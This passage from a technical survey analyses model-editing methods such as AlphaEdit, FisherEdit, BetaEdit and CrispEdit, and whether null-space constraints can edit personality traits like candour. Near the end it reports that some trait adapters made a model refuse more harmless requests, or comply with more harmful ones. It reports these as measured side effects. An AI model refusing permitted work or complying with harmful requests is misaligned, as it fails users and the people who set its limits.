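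Part of the gain in specificity may also come simply from making the edit weaker, since an edit that does nothing leaves every neighbouring fact intact. Liu and colleagues saw this pattern across 10,000 CounterFact edits with a fixed penalty. Edits with low editability tended to fail and did little damage, while those with high editability tended to succeed and did more. A fairer test of the threshold would lower $\lambda$ along with $\tau$ and compare specificity at equal efficacy. (The formula is exact only for a single edit, because edits in a batch can conflict.)

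### FisherEdit's weighted penalty

Yang and colleagues conclude that preservation should depend on which weights an update changes. Their method, FisherEdit, drops the projector and minimises

$$\|\Delta K_1 - R\|^2 + \|\Delta K_p\|^2 + \lambda\sum_{i,j}F_{ij}\,\Delta_{ij}^2$$

Here $R$ is the change in output that the edits still need to produce, and $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits, as in AlphaEdit. The number $F_{ij}$ estimates the importance of one weight. It is the squared gradient of the unedited model's loss with respect to that weight, averaged over 1,000 questions from the MMLU knowledge test. The penalty for changing a weight is larger when $F_{ij}$ is high, so the solution puts more of the edit into weights that matter less.

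Yang and colleagues derive the weighting by approximating how far an edit shifts the model's predictions, as measured by the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The divergence is zero when $\Delta = 0$ and has zero slope there, so for small updates the second-order term dominates. That term involves the Fisher information matrix, which has an entry for every pair of weights, so it is far too large to store. Keeping only its diagonal gives the sum above, up to a constant. The argument depends on small updates and ignores interactions between weights.

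FisherEdit beat AlphaEdit's average CounterFact score by 1.10 points on Llama, 2.37 on Qwen and 1.39 on Olmo. When Yang and colleagues gave AlphaEdit its best $\lambda$ for each model, the margins shrank to 0.29, 1.89 and 0.98. They repeated the Llama comparison with three random orderings of the edits, and FisherEdit led by 0.93 on average, but the gain came almost entirely from generalisation. The weighted penalty preserved neighbouring facts only about as well as AlphaEdit did, with specificity of 73.91 for FisherEdit and 73.75 for AlphaEdit.

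Other benchmarks give better evidence of preservation. AlphaEdit's scores dropped noticeably on HumanEval and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while FisherEdit's held steady. Ripple includes checks on other facts about the edited person. On its specificity measure, FisherEdit scored 42.28 with Olmo and AlphaEdit scored 33.39. In one example, both methods changed a man's occupation to art dealer, but only the model edited with FisherEdit still named the university he had attended. This kind of damage is relevant to trait edits, which may need to preserve another trait of the same character.

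Yang and colleagues also tried FisherEdit with every $F_{ij}$ set to one, which leaves a plain size penalty and no projector. Their results on Llama allow a more direct comparison than the one they draw:

| Method | $\lambda$ | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 1 | 99.79 | 90.15 | 73.25 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.001 | 99.90 | 90.77 | 74.95 |
| Plain size penalty, no projector | 0.001 | 99.90 | 91.02 | 72.22 |
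| FisherEdit | 0.001 | 99.90 | 90.92 | 75.68 |

At $\lambda = 0.001$, specificity is 2.73 points higher with the projector than without it. These are single runs, but AlphaEdit's specificity had a standard deviation of only 0.30 across the three orderings. The projector probably does some of the preserving when the size penalty is weak, and in this comparison it provides most of the specificity that the Fisher weights add. This doesn't fit easily with the claim that switching the projector off makes little difference. Still, 2.73 points is small compared with the collapse when $\lambda$ is too low.

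### BetaEdit's case for keeping the projector

*BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) had made a similar diagnosis in May but drew a different conclusion. It focuses on *knowledge leakage*, the part of each update that AlphaEdit's projection lets through because its null space is only approximate, and measures it as the total change in the layer's output on $K_0$. Over 2,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B, AlphaEdit's leakage kept growing and often exceeded that of MEMIT, which has no projector.

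They also explain why protecting earlier edits helps preserve general ability. The term for $K_p$ makes new updates less likely to reuse the directions of past edits, so the updates reinforce each other less. They prove that the term reduces the accumulated weight change, provided that the edits don't oppose each other. Other ways of shrinking updates worked less well. Doubling MEMIT's penalty on $K_0$, replacing the earlier keys with random ones, and deleting the smallest entries of each update all reduced the accumulated change somewhat, but made the edits less successful.

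BetaEdit makes two changes to AlphaEdit:

- It restores the penalty on $K_0$, with a weight $\lambda_1$, to limit whatever gets through the projector.
- It recomputes the projector, for example every 1,000 edits, from a matrix that also covers the earlier edits, $C = \lambda_1K_0K_0^\top + K_pK_p^\top$.

Liu, Liu and Li tested this by making edits one at a time and counting an edit as successful only if the new answer was the model's top prediction. After 10,000 CounterFact edits on LLaMA3, BetaEdit's efficacy was 73.2, while AlphaEdit and MEMIT both scored zero. The model edited with BetaEdit still scored 57.4 on MMLU, though its specificity had fallen from 21.8 to 10.2. On GPT-J, BetaEdit's efficacy was only slightly higher than AlphaEdit's, at 86.0 against 82.6.

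The results at 5,000 edits are more informative about the projector. On LLaMA3, AlphaEdit had already fallen to zero, but MEMIT scored 87.1 and BetaEdit 89.0. All three methods included the term for earlier edits. A strong penalty on $K_0$ with no projector therefore preserved far more than AlphaEdit's projector did, which supports Yang and colleagues. But removing either of BetaEdit's two changes also reduced its efficacy on LLaMA3 to zero by 5,000 edits. When Liu, Liu and Li gave MEMIT and two related methods a projector that covered past edits, none of the three had collapsed after 10,000 edits.

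BetaEdit's new projector may work partly because its threshold is stricter, and not only because it covers past edits. The formula multiplies $K_0K_0^\top$ by $\lambda_1$ before applying a threshold of 0.02. With $\lambda_1 = 3{,}000$, one of the values tested, a direction counts as used once its original eigenvalue exceeds about 0.000007. If the code follows the formula, BetaEdit's projector removes many more directions than AlphaEdit's.

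The geometry-aware paper, which shares authors with *BetaEdit*, also found that protecting more directions can help. Its method, GEdit, protects the smallest set of directions that accounts for a chosen share of the variation in keys, such as 85%. Adding this protection to AlphaEdit raised its efficacy after 10,000 single edits on LLaMA3 from zero to 77.8. Adjusting $\lambda$ for each edit only delayed the collapse from 2,000 edits to 5,000. Adding the protection also replaced AlphaEdit's preservation term with one from a statistical model of the keys, so the result isn't a clean test of $\tau$, but it shows that protecting more directions doesn't always reduce efficacy. The same paper found that greater leakage didn't always mean lower specificity, so leakage, which *BetaEdit* uses to measure damage, is only a rough guide.

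The number of updates may explain much of the disagreement. Yang and colleagues changed each layer about ten times, once per batch of edits. Liu, Liu and Li changed each layer up to 10,000 times, so small disturbances had much longer to accumulate. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) tracked AlphaEdit through 100 batches of 100 edits on LLaMA3. The dominant singular directions rotated steadily, and their similarity to the original directions fell below 0.3 by the end, while general ability collapsed.

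The personality edits in PALETTE used twelve separate edits per trait, which is much closer to Yang and colleagues' setting. At that scale, the default projector is unlikely to do much. However, a test in *BetaEdit* suggests that even a short series of trait edits could be risky. When Liu, Liu and Li took keys from the last token of each prompt instead of the subject's name, efficacy on LLaMA3 after 300 edits fell from 96.8 to 54.7, even with protection for earlier edits. By 2,000 edits the model was unusable. They attribute this to interference between edits whose prompts share last tokens such as "is". PALETTE takes all twelve of its keys at the word "I". Those keys differ somewhat with context, but they probably overlap much more than keys taken from the names of twelve unrelated towns.

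### What a trait experiment would need to report

Suppose someone uses AlphaEdit at its default settings to make a model more candid, and the model's other traits stay the same. The projector may have had almost no effect, in which case the experiment shows only that a small weight change can raise candour without changing other traits much. If the edit fails, the projector may have removed the directions needed to raise candour, or $\lambda$ may have shrunk the update too much. Judging null-space editing from either result requires knowing $\tau$ and $\lambda$ and comparing against a run with the same $\lambda$ but no projector.

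Even the term "default settings" is ambiguous, because papers report different values. Fang and colleagues give a threshold of 0.01 and write their formula with a size penalty of 1, and Yang and colleagues also treat 1 as the published value. *BetaEdit* attributes a threshold of 0.02 and a size penalty of 10 to Fang and colleagues' paper. With $a = 4$, a single edit would achieve 80% of the desired change at $\lambda = 1$ but only 29% at $\lambda = 10$.

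A trait experiment should also report $a/(a+\lambda)$ for its edit keys. Calculating this ratio takes little compute once the projector exists, and it would show before any behavioural test whether the settings allow a single edit to have much effect.

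## Why traits are harder: the edited and preserved inputs overlap

An edit that makes the model say the Space Needle is in Paris should change the output only for inputs that mention the Space Needle. An edit that makes the model more candid should change its answers whether a user asks about a poem, a rash or a business plan. On those same inputs, the model should keep its knowledge of poetry, medicine and business, its warmth, and its readiness to refuse. The inputs to change and the inputs to preserve are therefore largely the same.

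The overlap problem is worst for *standing traits*, tendencies such as candour that are meant to show on nearly all inputs. It is less severe for *conditional behaviours*, which are meant to show only on a recognisable class of inputs, such as requests for help with building a weapon.

There is some reason to think models have traits of this kind. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) says that persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as malice, change behaviour across almost all contexts. It also says that fine-tuning can have the same effect as adding one fixed vector to the hidden state every time the model runs. Copying that effect with a weight update would require roughly the same shift in output for every key.

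### Two demands on the same keys

AlphaEdit's condition, $\Delta K_0 = 0$, covers every weighted sum of the preserved keys as well as the keys themselves. If an edit key $k$ is such a sum, then $k = K_0c$ for some list of weights $c$, and

$$\Delta k = \Delta K_0 c = 0$$

The layer's output for $k$ provably can't change under any update that meets the condition, so a better way of solving for $\Delta$ wouldn't remove this limit.

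For a standing trait such as candor, the editor wants $\Delta k = r$ on ordinary inputs, where $r$ is the shift that makes the output more candid. If the preserved set also consists of ordinary inputs, the condition requires $\Delta k = 0$ on them.

### How much of the change gets through

In practice, part of a trait's key may lie outside the directions that the preserved set uses. By the single-edit formula given earlier, an edit with key $k$ then achieves this share of the wanted change:

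$$\frac{\|Pk\|^2}{\lambda + \|Pk\|^2}$$

For example, suppose the preserved keys are $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, so the projector keeps only the third coordinate. A fact-like key, $(0.2,0,1)$, lies mostly along that coordinate and has $\|Pk\|^2 = 1$. A trait-like key, $(0.8,0.6,0.1)$, is about the same length but lies mostly along the preserved directions, so $\|Pk\|^2$ is only 0.01. The table shows how far each edit succeeds and how far it unintentionally shifts an unlisted input, $(0,0,1)$, both as percentages of the wanted change.

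| Size penalty $\lambda$ | Fact edit: share achieved | Fact edit: shift at $(0,0,1)$ | Trait edit: share achieved | Trait edit: shift at $(0,0,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 91% | 9% | 91% |
| close to 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1,000% |

Lowering $\lambda$ makes the trait edit work, but the output for the unlisted input then moves by ten times the shift intended for the trait-like input. The ratio is the same at every $\lambda$ because, after projection, the trait-like key is $(0,0,0.1)$ and the unlisted key is $(0,0,1)$. The outputs for both preserved keys stay exactly the same at every $\lambda$, so testing on the preserved set would not reveal the problem.

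Without the projector, the trait edit at $\lambda = 1$ would achieve 50% of the intended change, and the two preserved inputs would shift by 40% and 30% of the intended change. Those shifts would be damage after a fact edit, but they are part of what the editor wanted if the trait should show on ordinary inputs.

### What a loose threshold leaves open

Keys in real models have thousands of entries, so the overlap between a trait's keys and the preserved ones is likely to be partial.

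Taken strictly, the proof rules out fact edits as well as trait edits. Liu and colleagues point out in *BetaEdit* that the matrix $K_0K_0^\top$ typically has full rank, so every possible key is a weighted sum of preserved keys. Both kinds of edit are possible only because of the threshold $\tau$, so facts and traits differ only in degree. Yang and colleagues found that the default projector removes only a few dozen directions, which might seem to leave plenty of room for a trait edit too.

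However, the constraint leaves the least room for change where a standing trait needs it. The threshold limits the average squared change on the preserved keys to at most $\tau\|\Delta P\|^2$. This limits the damage from a fact edit, but it also limits a trait edit, which is meant to change the output on ordinary inputs. To shift the output on the preserved inputs by as much as $r$, the update must be at least $1/\sqrt{\tau}$ times the size of $r$, or at least ten times at Fang and colleagues' threshold of 0.01.

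The size penalty discourages an update that large. After projection, the average preserved key has a squared length of at most $\tau$, because the square of an average can't exceed the average of the squares. At $\lambda = 1$, a single edit aimed at that average key would achieve at most 0.01/1.01, or about 1%, of the intended change.

Using more edit prompts helps, since the objective then counts the error once per prompt and the size penalty only once. For $n$ prompts whose keys have the same average as the preserved set, the average share achieved is at most

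$$\frac{n\tau}{n\tau + \lambda}$$

With $\tau = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 1$, the limit is 11% for twelve prompts, the number PALETTE used for one personality change, and 50% for a hundred. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.001 raises the limit for twelve prompts to 99%. But reaching that limit would require an update nearly ten times the size of $r$, and inputs with large components along the remaining directions could shift much further than intended, like $(0,0,1)$ in the toy case.

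These limits follow from the definition of the threshold rather than from experiments, but they assume that only one layer is edited and that the edit keys and the preserved keys have the same average. Small shifts in several layers could add up. A sample of Wikipedia statements may also differ from the conversations in which a trait should show. That would leave more room for the edit, but the constraint would also protect those conversations less.

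A single ordinary prompt could still be easy to edit. Its key can have a small component in each of the more than 14,000 directions the projector keeps, and together these could add up to a large $\|Pk\|^2$. But an edit that works this way relies mostly on what distinguishes that prompt from the average one, so it is unlikely to carry over to other prompts. A constrained trait edit would then have high efficacy on the prompts used to write it but generalise poorly to others. This is a conjecture about real models.

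### Fact keys overlap too

Edits to facts also face this problem, because keys for different subjects have much in common. For example, the model represents each subject as a proper noun. In *SUIT*, Park, Kim and Jo (2025) measured how much of an edit acts through this common part. They collected the keys of 10,000 named entities and took enough of the main directions to account for 40% of the keys' total squared length on LLaMA3. They treat these directions as shared by entities in general and the rest as specific to particular entities.

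They then split the effect of each method's updates between the two parts. In the first edited layer, the shared part accounted for 46% of AlphaEdit's effect on the edited prompts, measured by squared size, and 81% of its effect on neighbouring prompts, whose answers should have stayed the same. So much of the spillover comes from the shared part. This also means AlphaEdit's projector leaves in place much of what subjects have in common, perhaps because it removes so few directions.

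SUIT removes the shared part from each edit key before solving for the update. After 1,000 edits to LLaMA3, SUIT's specificity was 74.2, compared with 31.0 for AlphaEdit. Its efficacy was slightly higher, at 99.7 compared with 97.3. Park and colleagues count specificity only on facts that the model got right before editing, so these specificity scores aren't comparable with earlier ones. SUIT also restricts how it chooses value vectors, so the change to the keys doesn't account for all of the improvement. When Park and colleagues removed a larger shared part, specificity kept improving, but beyond a certain point efficacy and generalisation fell.

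A fact edit can therefore do without much of what its key shares with other keys, because the part specific to the Space Needle is enough to identify it. An edit for a standing trait has to work across prompts, and the features specific to one prompt are missing from the next, so the edit has to use features the prompts share.

*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) used model editing to give a model an expert's way of evaluating things. The edits could make small, useful shifts, but they often worked poorly when the expert's behaviour was far from the model's own. Overlap between the edited and preserved inputs would produce this pattern, but so would expert judgments that don't follow a stable rule, which the paper raises as a possible problem.

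### What personality neurons show

The most detailed measurements of traits in key space come from *DPN-LE* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The method looks for the neurons that carry personality in LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then adjusts them while the model is running, leaving the weights unchanged.

The recorded activations are the keys, which are the inputs to the second MLP matrix. Each neuron's activation is one coordinate of a key, so saying that certain neurons carry a trait means that those coordinates change with the trait.

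For each of the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), they took 1,000 questions and paired each with a description of a person high in the trait and with one of a person low in it. They told the model to answer in character and recorded the key at the prompt's last token. A neuron had to pass two tests to count as trait-specific:

- The gap between its average activation on the high and low prompts had to exceed 0.8 standard deviations. This measure, Cohen's *d*, shows how reliably the neuron separates the two groups.
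- The gap also had to be among the largest 0.5% in absolute size, so that adjusting the neuron would have a noticeable effect.

About 72 neurons per layer passed both tests in LLaMA. An earlier method, NPTI, adjusts around 20,000 neurons across the model for each direction of a trait, whereas DPN-LE adjusts about 1,400. To strengthen a trait, DPN-LE adds a multiple of the average high–low gap to each selected neuron. GPT-4o rated the resulting personality at 9.11 out of 10 on average, close to NPTI's 9.43.

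The 72 neurons are only the most responsive ones. In layer 12 of LLaMA, between 21% of neurons (for agreeableness) and 40% (for openness) passed the first test alone. In layer 14 of Qwen, 34% to 50% did. If each of the five traits affects between a fifth and a half of a layer's neurons, the traits must share many of them.

These percentages probably overstate how much of the key concerns a disposition. The high and low prompts contain different descriptions, so some neurons may activate differently because one prompt describes an anxious person, even if those neurons don't make the model's answer anxious.

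Zheng and colleagues conclude that many neurons serve both personality and general knowledge, but neither of the two reasons they give is direct evidence.

One is a set of plots that reduce the keys to two dimensions, in which high-trait and low-trait samples form separate clusters from layer 12 onwards. Zheng and colleagues describe the neurons in the area between the clusters as multifunctional. But each point is a sample, not a neuron, and every sample is a personality prompt. The plots can show that opposite traits look different, but they include no general-knowledge inputs to compare with the personality prompts.

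The other reason is that adjusting personality neurons damages other abilities. The unmodified LLaMA model solved 75.4% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic questions. NPTI lowered that score by an average of 16 percentage points for high-trait settings and 41 for low-trait ones, including 66 for low openness. DPN-LE reduced the average losses to 10 and 5 points, respectively.

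On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, exact-match accuracy fell by 5.1 points (high) and 6.5 points (low) with NPTI, and by 6.2 and 8.2 points with DPN-LE. DPN-LE therefore did slightly more damage to recall, even though it adjusts far fewer neurons and selects them for being specific to personality. Even this comparison favours DPN-LE, because its capability tests used a weaker setting that scored only 8.02 for personality. A second version of DPN-LE, which gives less weight to neurons that separate the groups less reliably, lost 4.0 and 5.9 points, slightly less than NPTI.

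This suggests that even the most trait-specific coordinates also carry facts, although adjusting almost any neurons strongly enough might disrupt recall. Adjusting the same number of randomly chosen neurons just as strongly would help separate the two explanations.

Sharing neurons is also a weaker condition than the overlap argument requires. The keys $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ use the same two neurons but are at right angles, so an update can change the output for one without affecting the other. The projector acts on directions like these, not on single neurons. DPN-LE's results make overlap plausible, but confirming it would require $\|Pk\|^2$ for a trait's edit keys, which Zheng and colleagues don't report.

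The choice of layer may also matter. AlphaEdit usually edits layers 4 to 8 in LLaMA3, but the high and low samples separate clearly only from layer 12. *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* (2026) compared the 500 most active neurons for different subject areas and found that nearly all pairs of subjects overlapped heavily in layer 5. The overlap was lower for dissimilar subjects in layers 15 and 25 and rose again by layer 35. The comparison involves subject matter, not personality, but it suggests that keys would be more separate in the middle layers than in those where AlphaEdit usually edits facts.

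### Traits that depend on the situation

A trait might also vary more between situations than the argument assumes. A person can be outgoing with friends and quiet at work. If models vary in the same way, an editor could treat extraversion as a collection of conditional behaviours.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Static Personas* by sorting personality questions into 30 topics. For each topic, they found the neurons whose frequency of activation differed by at least 10 percentage points between prompts that asked for a trait and prompts that asked for its opposite. These neurons varied from topic to topic. In a two-dimensional plot, the topics farthest apart within a single trait were about as far apart as different traits were.

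Part of this variation probably comes from the topics. The plotted vectors record how often each selected neuron was active, not how much the trait changed its activity, so the vectors for a question about cooking and one about politics would differ even if the trait had the same effect on both.

Wei and colleagues' steering method, IRIS, adjusts the neurons belonging to the topics most similar to the current question, whereas NPTI uses one set of neurons for every topic. IRIS scored 9.59 for personality on average, and NPTI scored 9.43. On a new benchmark that Wei and colleagues built to cover all 30 topics, IRIS scored 9.26 and NPTI scored 9.09. One set of neurons works almost as well as sets matched to the topic, so Big Five traits look closer to standing traits than to collections of separate behaviours.

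Other dispositions are conditional. For example, a model should refuse a request for a bomb recipe but answer one for a bread recipe. For refusal, the edit keys can come from harmful requests and the preserved set from harmless ones. If harmful requests activate a direction that harmless ones rarely activate, $\|Pk\|^2$ can be large and the constraint does not block the edit. AlphaSteer, an activation-steering method discussed later, depends on the same kind of separation.

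Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, give some reason to doubt that the edited and preserved inputs separate cleanly. They ran 5,000 mathematics problems and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts through several Llama and Qwen models, recorded the hidden state at the last generated token, and compared the main directions that each set used. The harmful prompts and the mathematics problems shared more directions than chance would predict. In some models, a harmful set overlapped more with the mathematics problems than with the other harmful set.

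Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that harmful inputs have no separate linear region, but a constrained edit might still work. They measured hidden states, whereas the keys are computed from those states by a further matrix and a nonlinear function, which could separate inputs that overlap beforehand. Two sets of inputs can also share most of their main directions and still differ consistently along a minor one. A constrained edit needs only one direction that is present in the keys of harmful prompts and mostly absent from those of preserved prompts. The overlap means the projector would probably remove part of a refusal edit's key, but it doesn't show that too little would remain for the edit to work.

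*FORGE* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how an editor can make a disposition conditional by narrowing the target. The method repairs toxic and biased text, which a model produces on only a small subset of inputs. It finds the point in the model's generated text where a toxicity classifier's score first crosses a limit. It then removes nearby tokens one at a time to see which contributes most to the score, and tries alternatives in that position. It sets the most likely harmless alternative as the target and marks the toxic ones for suppression.

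This turns a general tendency into something like a fact edit, with one position in one context and a definite replacement. One version then makes the change with an AlphaEdit-style update, using neutral text as the preserved set. Hsu and colleagues report that this version reduced bias and toxicity more than fine-tuning did across five models, with only a small loss in general language modelling. The constraint evidently did not prevent these edits from working. But FORGE also undoes any update that makes the new sentence more toxic than the old one, so its success is due to this filtering as well as the editing method.

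The same approach would be hard to apply to candour. An evasive answer may have no particular token where the evasion begins, and an edit based on a few hundred such answers would still need to change the model's behaviour in conversations unlike any of them. If the overlap argument is right, null-space constraints should suit edits to toxicity and refusal better than edits to personality. Truthfulness should fall in between, because it matters for every factual question, but models tend to fail on recognisable ones, such as questions that invite a popular misconception.

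## What to preserve when there is no list of facts

A null-space constraint on a trait edit requires choosing what to put in $K_0$, even though no list of statements can fully describe a character. For example, an edit might be meant to make a model more candid without changing its warmth, caution or arithmetic.

### Where the preserved inputs could come from

The easiest choice is to keep the Wikipedia sample, which probably protects factual recall during a trait edit about as well as during a fact edit. But a model shows warmth when, for example, a user describes a bad day at work, and the keys from that conversation may lie partly outside the directions spanned by the keys from Wikipedia statements. If so, the constraint only partly protects warmth.

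Ordinary requests and the model's own replies would cover more of the situations in which character shows. *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) gives some support for using model-written text. It tested fine-tuning methods that use a sample of text to try to keep existing abilities, and compared two samples: text generated by a model and NQ Open, a single question-answering dataset. The generated text preserved performance more consistently across three benchmarks.

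Capability benchmarks are a third source for the preserved set, but they mostly protect the abilities they test. Evidence for this comes from model compression, where engineers use a small text sample to decide which parts of a model's computation to keep accurate. *Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation* (2025) reports that using mathematics questions as the sample improved mathematics scores after compression by 5.92 points. An edit made with a preserved set built from benchmarks would therefore look safe on those benchmarks, even if it changed the model's character in unintended ways.

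That leaves prompts chosen to bring out the other traits. The closest thing to a ready-made collection comes from Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They wrote at least 150 questions for each of 24 traits, including sycophancy, power-seeking and spitefulness, and replaced questions that also brought out other traits.

The constraint freezes the layer's whole output on a preserved prompt, not just the part that carries warmth. A prompt in which a user shares a weak poem calls for both warmth and candour. If that prompt is in $K_0$, the edit can't make the reply more candid. This is the same overlap problem as before, and better filtering won't remove it.

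Trait prompts are therefore probably more useful for testing an edit than for constraining it. Varied requests with the model's own replies seem to be the best starting point for the constraint. An edit to a conditional behaviour is easier to constrain, which is why FORGE can use neutral text when it edits toxicity.

### Which tokens to record, and how many samples

AlphaEdit takes one key from each statement, at the last token of the subject. A request for advice has no subject in that sense. An editor could instead record the key at the last token of the prompt, as Zheng and colleagues did for personality. But a trait shows throughout a reply, so protecting the whole reply means recording the key at every token of it.

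Fang, Tzou and colleagues (2026) measured how many directions this leaves free in *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA*. They had Qwen2.5-3B write out solutions to mathematics problems and recorded the input to each layer at every token. Then they excluded the directions that made up 99% of the total squared size of these inputs. For the second MLP matrix, which AlphaEdit edits, an average of 45% of directions remained free across six layers.

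The share of free directions varied widely around this average. It was two thirds in layer 6 but only 15% in layer 24, even with a preserved set that contained only mathematics. Personality seems to separate more clearly after the early layers, but moving a trait edit deeper into the model may leave less room for it.

Fang, Tzou and colleagues also found that the free directions hardly changed beyond about 512 examples. The compression study found little gain beyond 64–128 samples. These counts can't be compared directly with AlphaEdit's 100,000 statements, because AlphaEdit gets one key from each statement, while a written-out solution provides one for every token.

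The units matter because $n$ keys can span at most $n$ directions. Fifty prompts for each of 24 traits, with one key per prompt, would span at most 1,200 of the 14,336 directions in LLaMA3-8B. Recording keys from whole replies would protect far more behaviour but could span far more directions.

A stable estimate can still be narrow. Five hundred mathematics solutions may give a very good estimate for mathematics but contain nothing about how the model comforts someone. After a few hundred examples of one kind, an editor should probably add different kinds of conversation rather than more of the same.

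### The price of a wider set

The number of input dimensions needed rises steeply as coverage widens. *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured this in a model that answers questions about video. Covering 95% of the squared size of new inputs took 7% of the input dimensions, and covering 99% took a quarter. The exact figures may differ for text models, but the rise is probably steep there too, because the inputs that Fang, Tzou and colleagues recorded were also concentrated in a few directions.

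For traits, the last few per cent could matter a lot. Suppose one conversation in a thousand involves a user in distress. The directions specific to those conversations add almost nothing to the total, so a 95% cut-off could leave them all unprotected. Raising the cut-off enough to include them would also protect thousands of unimportant directions and shrink the space for the edit.

An editor can partly solve this problem by giving rare but important conversations more weight in $K_0K_0^\top$, which pushes their directions above the threshold without lowering the threshold for everything else. Someone then has to decide how much a reply to a distressed user matters compared with a reply about cooking. Sampling Wikipedia at random avoids most of that judgement when the aim is to preserve facts.

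### Which changes count as spillover

Changing one trait changes others, so an editor also has to decide which of those changes are acceptable. To measure these side effects, Hunter and colleagues raised each of 24 traits in up to three models, using four methods: an instruction in the system prompt, eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 example replies, and reinforcement learning with a judge model's trait score as the reward. They then had the judge score every other trait and expressed the changes in comparable units.

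The average change in the other traits was about a quarter of the change in the target trait, and it grew as the target trait changed more. Some of these changes are hard to justify as part of the target trait. For example, fine-tuning for cooperation made models more punitive and more willing to comply with harmful requests.

Correlations between traits in people are a weak guide to which traits an edit should be allowed to change together. When Hunter and colleagues used these correlations to predict the spillover from fine-tuning, the predictions correlated with the results at only 0.32. Cooperation training even lowered agreeableness, the opposite of what we would expect from human psychology.

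Requiring every other trait to stay fixed can also weaken the intended change. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), forcing the steering vectors for all five Big Five traits to be at right angles reduced the overlap between traits but made steering much weaker, so the final method separated only the pairs that overlapped strongly. Some traits seem to move together because of how models represent them.

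Some spillover clearly doesn't come from the traits themselves, though. Spillover from fine-tuning one model correlated at 0.71 with spillover from fine-tuning the others, but at only 0.42 with spillover from reinforcement learning on the same model. If the traits themselves fixed the links between them, the training method should matter less. Hunter and colleagues also found changes that appear whichever trait they target, which they call *drift*. In Qwen3.5-9B, drift moved the model back towards its state before instruction training.

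Editing a trait in both directions can distinguish side effects caused by links between traits from those caused by the editing procedure. If raising candour lowers warmth and lowering candour raises warmth, the traits are linked, and the editor should decide in advance how much of that link to accept. If both edits lower warmth, the editing procedure is the more likely cause, and the change should count as spillover however the editor defines candour.

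The editor would have to run this test on the particular edit being made. In fine-tuning, the effect of trait A on trait B poorly predicted the effect of B on A (a correlation of 0.18), so knowing how a warmth edit changes candour is little help in predicting how a candour edit changes warmth.

### Persona Cartography

Baines and colleagues took a different approach in *Persona Cartography* (July 2026), putting the list of things to preserve into the training data. They trained ten LoRA adapters per model, one to raise and one to lower each of the Big Five traits, and tested the approach on six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

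Each adapter starts from a short written description of a character that is high or low in one trait, with the other four held constant. A larger teacher model writes two replies to each prompt, one that fits the description and one that doesn't, and training makes the fitting reply more likely. A second stage trains the model on text in which it reflects on its character and talks to itself. Correlations between traits were lower when the teacher wrote both replies than when the smaller model's own reply served as the bad example. This may be because two replies from the same model probably differ less in ways unrelated to the trait.

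On Llama-3.1-8B, each of the ten adapters changed its target trait the most but also changed the others. When Baines and colleagues combined an adapter that lowers conscientiousness with one that raises extraversion, both target scores were close to those produced by the single adapters. The effects on the remaining three traits were harder to predict from the single adapters' effects.

Some of the more worrying effects were on behaviour outside the Big Five. Lowering agreeableness made Llama comply with more harmful requests. Raising it made the model resist more jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), but also refuse more harmless requests. Adding the adapter for high conscientiousness kept most of the jailbreak resistance with few extra refusals of harmless requests. A preserved set that covered only the other four traits could miss all of these effects.

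There was also drift. A control adapter, trained on a description that specified no change in any trait, changed how often Llama apologised after a user wrongly corrected it, by almost as much as the adapter for high agreeableness did. Baines and colleagues also derived four traits from the model's own conversations rather than from human categories. The adapter for raising one of these traits, initiative, and the adapter for lowering it both reduced another, epistemic caution. By the two-direction test, this looks like an effect of the training procedure.

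Single adapters did little or no damage to capability scores. When five adapters were combined on Llama, MMLU scores mostly held steady until the combined strength passed that of about two full-scale adapters, after which they were much more likely to fall. Larger models degraded less. The evidence outside Llama is thinner because the other five models were tested only on a personality questionnaire and MMLU, except for Gemma-3-27B, which was also tested for frustration over impossible problems.

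None of the adapters uses a null-space constraint, but they offer an easy way to test whether one could work. The trait changes stayed strong when Baines and colleagues reduced the adapters to rank one, where the change to each matrix responds to a single input direction. The adapters are public. If they include the second MLP matrices, anyone could multiply the input directions for those matrices by AlphaEdit's projector and measure how much remains. If most of it remains at a threshold strict enough to protect conversations, the overlap problem is milder than the geometry suggests. If little remains, that would be weaker evidence against the constraint, since training with the constraint from the start might find another direction.

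### CrispEdit: protecting predictions instead of activations

AlphaEdit keeps a layer's output the same on preserved inputs. Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, argue that this is stricter than necessary, because many changes to a layer's output barely affect what the model goes on to predict. They look for new weights $\theta$, starting from the old ones $\theta_0$, that solve

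$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{edit}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \tfrac12(\theta-\theta_0)^\top G\,(\theta-\theta_0)\le\varepsilon$$

Here $L_{\text{edit}}$ is the error on the edits, and $G$ measures how sharply predictions on a sample of capability text change as the weights move. The weights can move a long way in a low-curvature direction with little effect on those predictions. For next-token prediction, the left side of the constraint approximates the KL divergence that FisherEdit starts from, but CrispEdit forbids movement along whole directions instead of penalising changes to important weights one by one.

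Like the full Fisher matrix, $G$ is far too big to store. Ikram and colleagues use an approximation called K-FAC, which treats each layer separately and splits its block of $G$ into two much smaller matrices:

$$G_{\text{layer}}\approx A\otimes S$$

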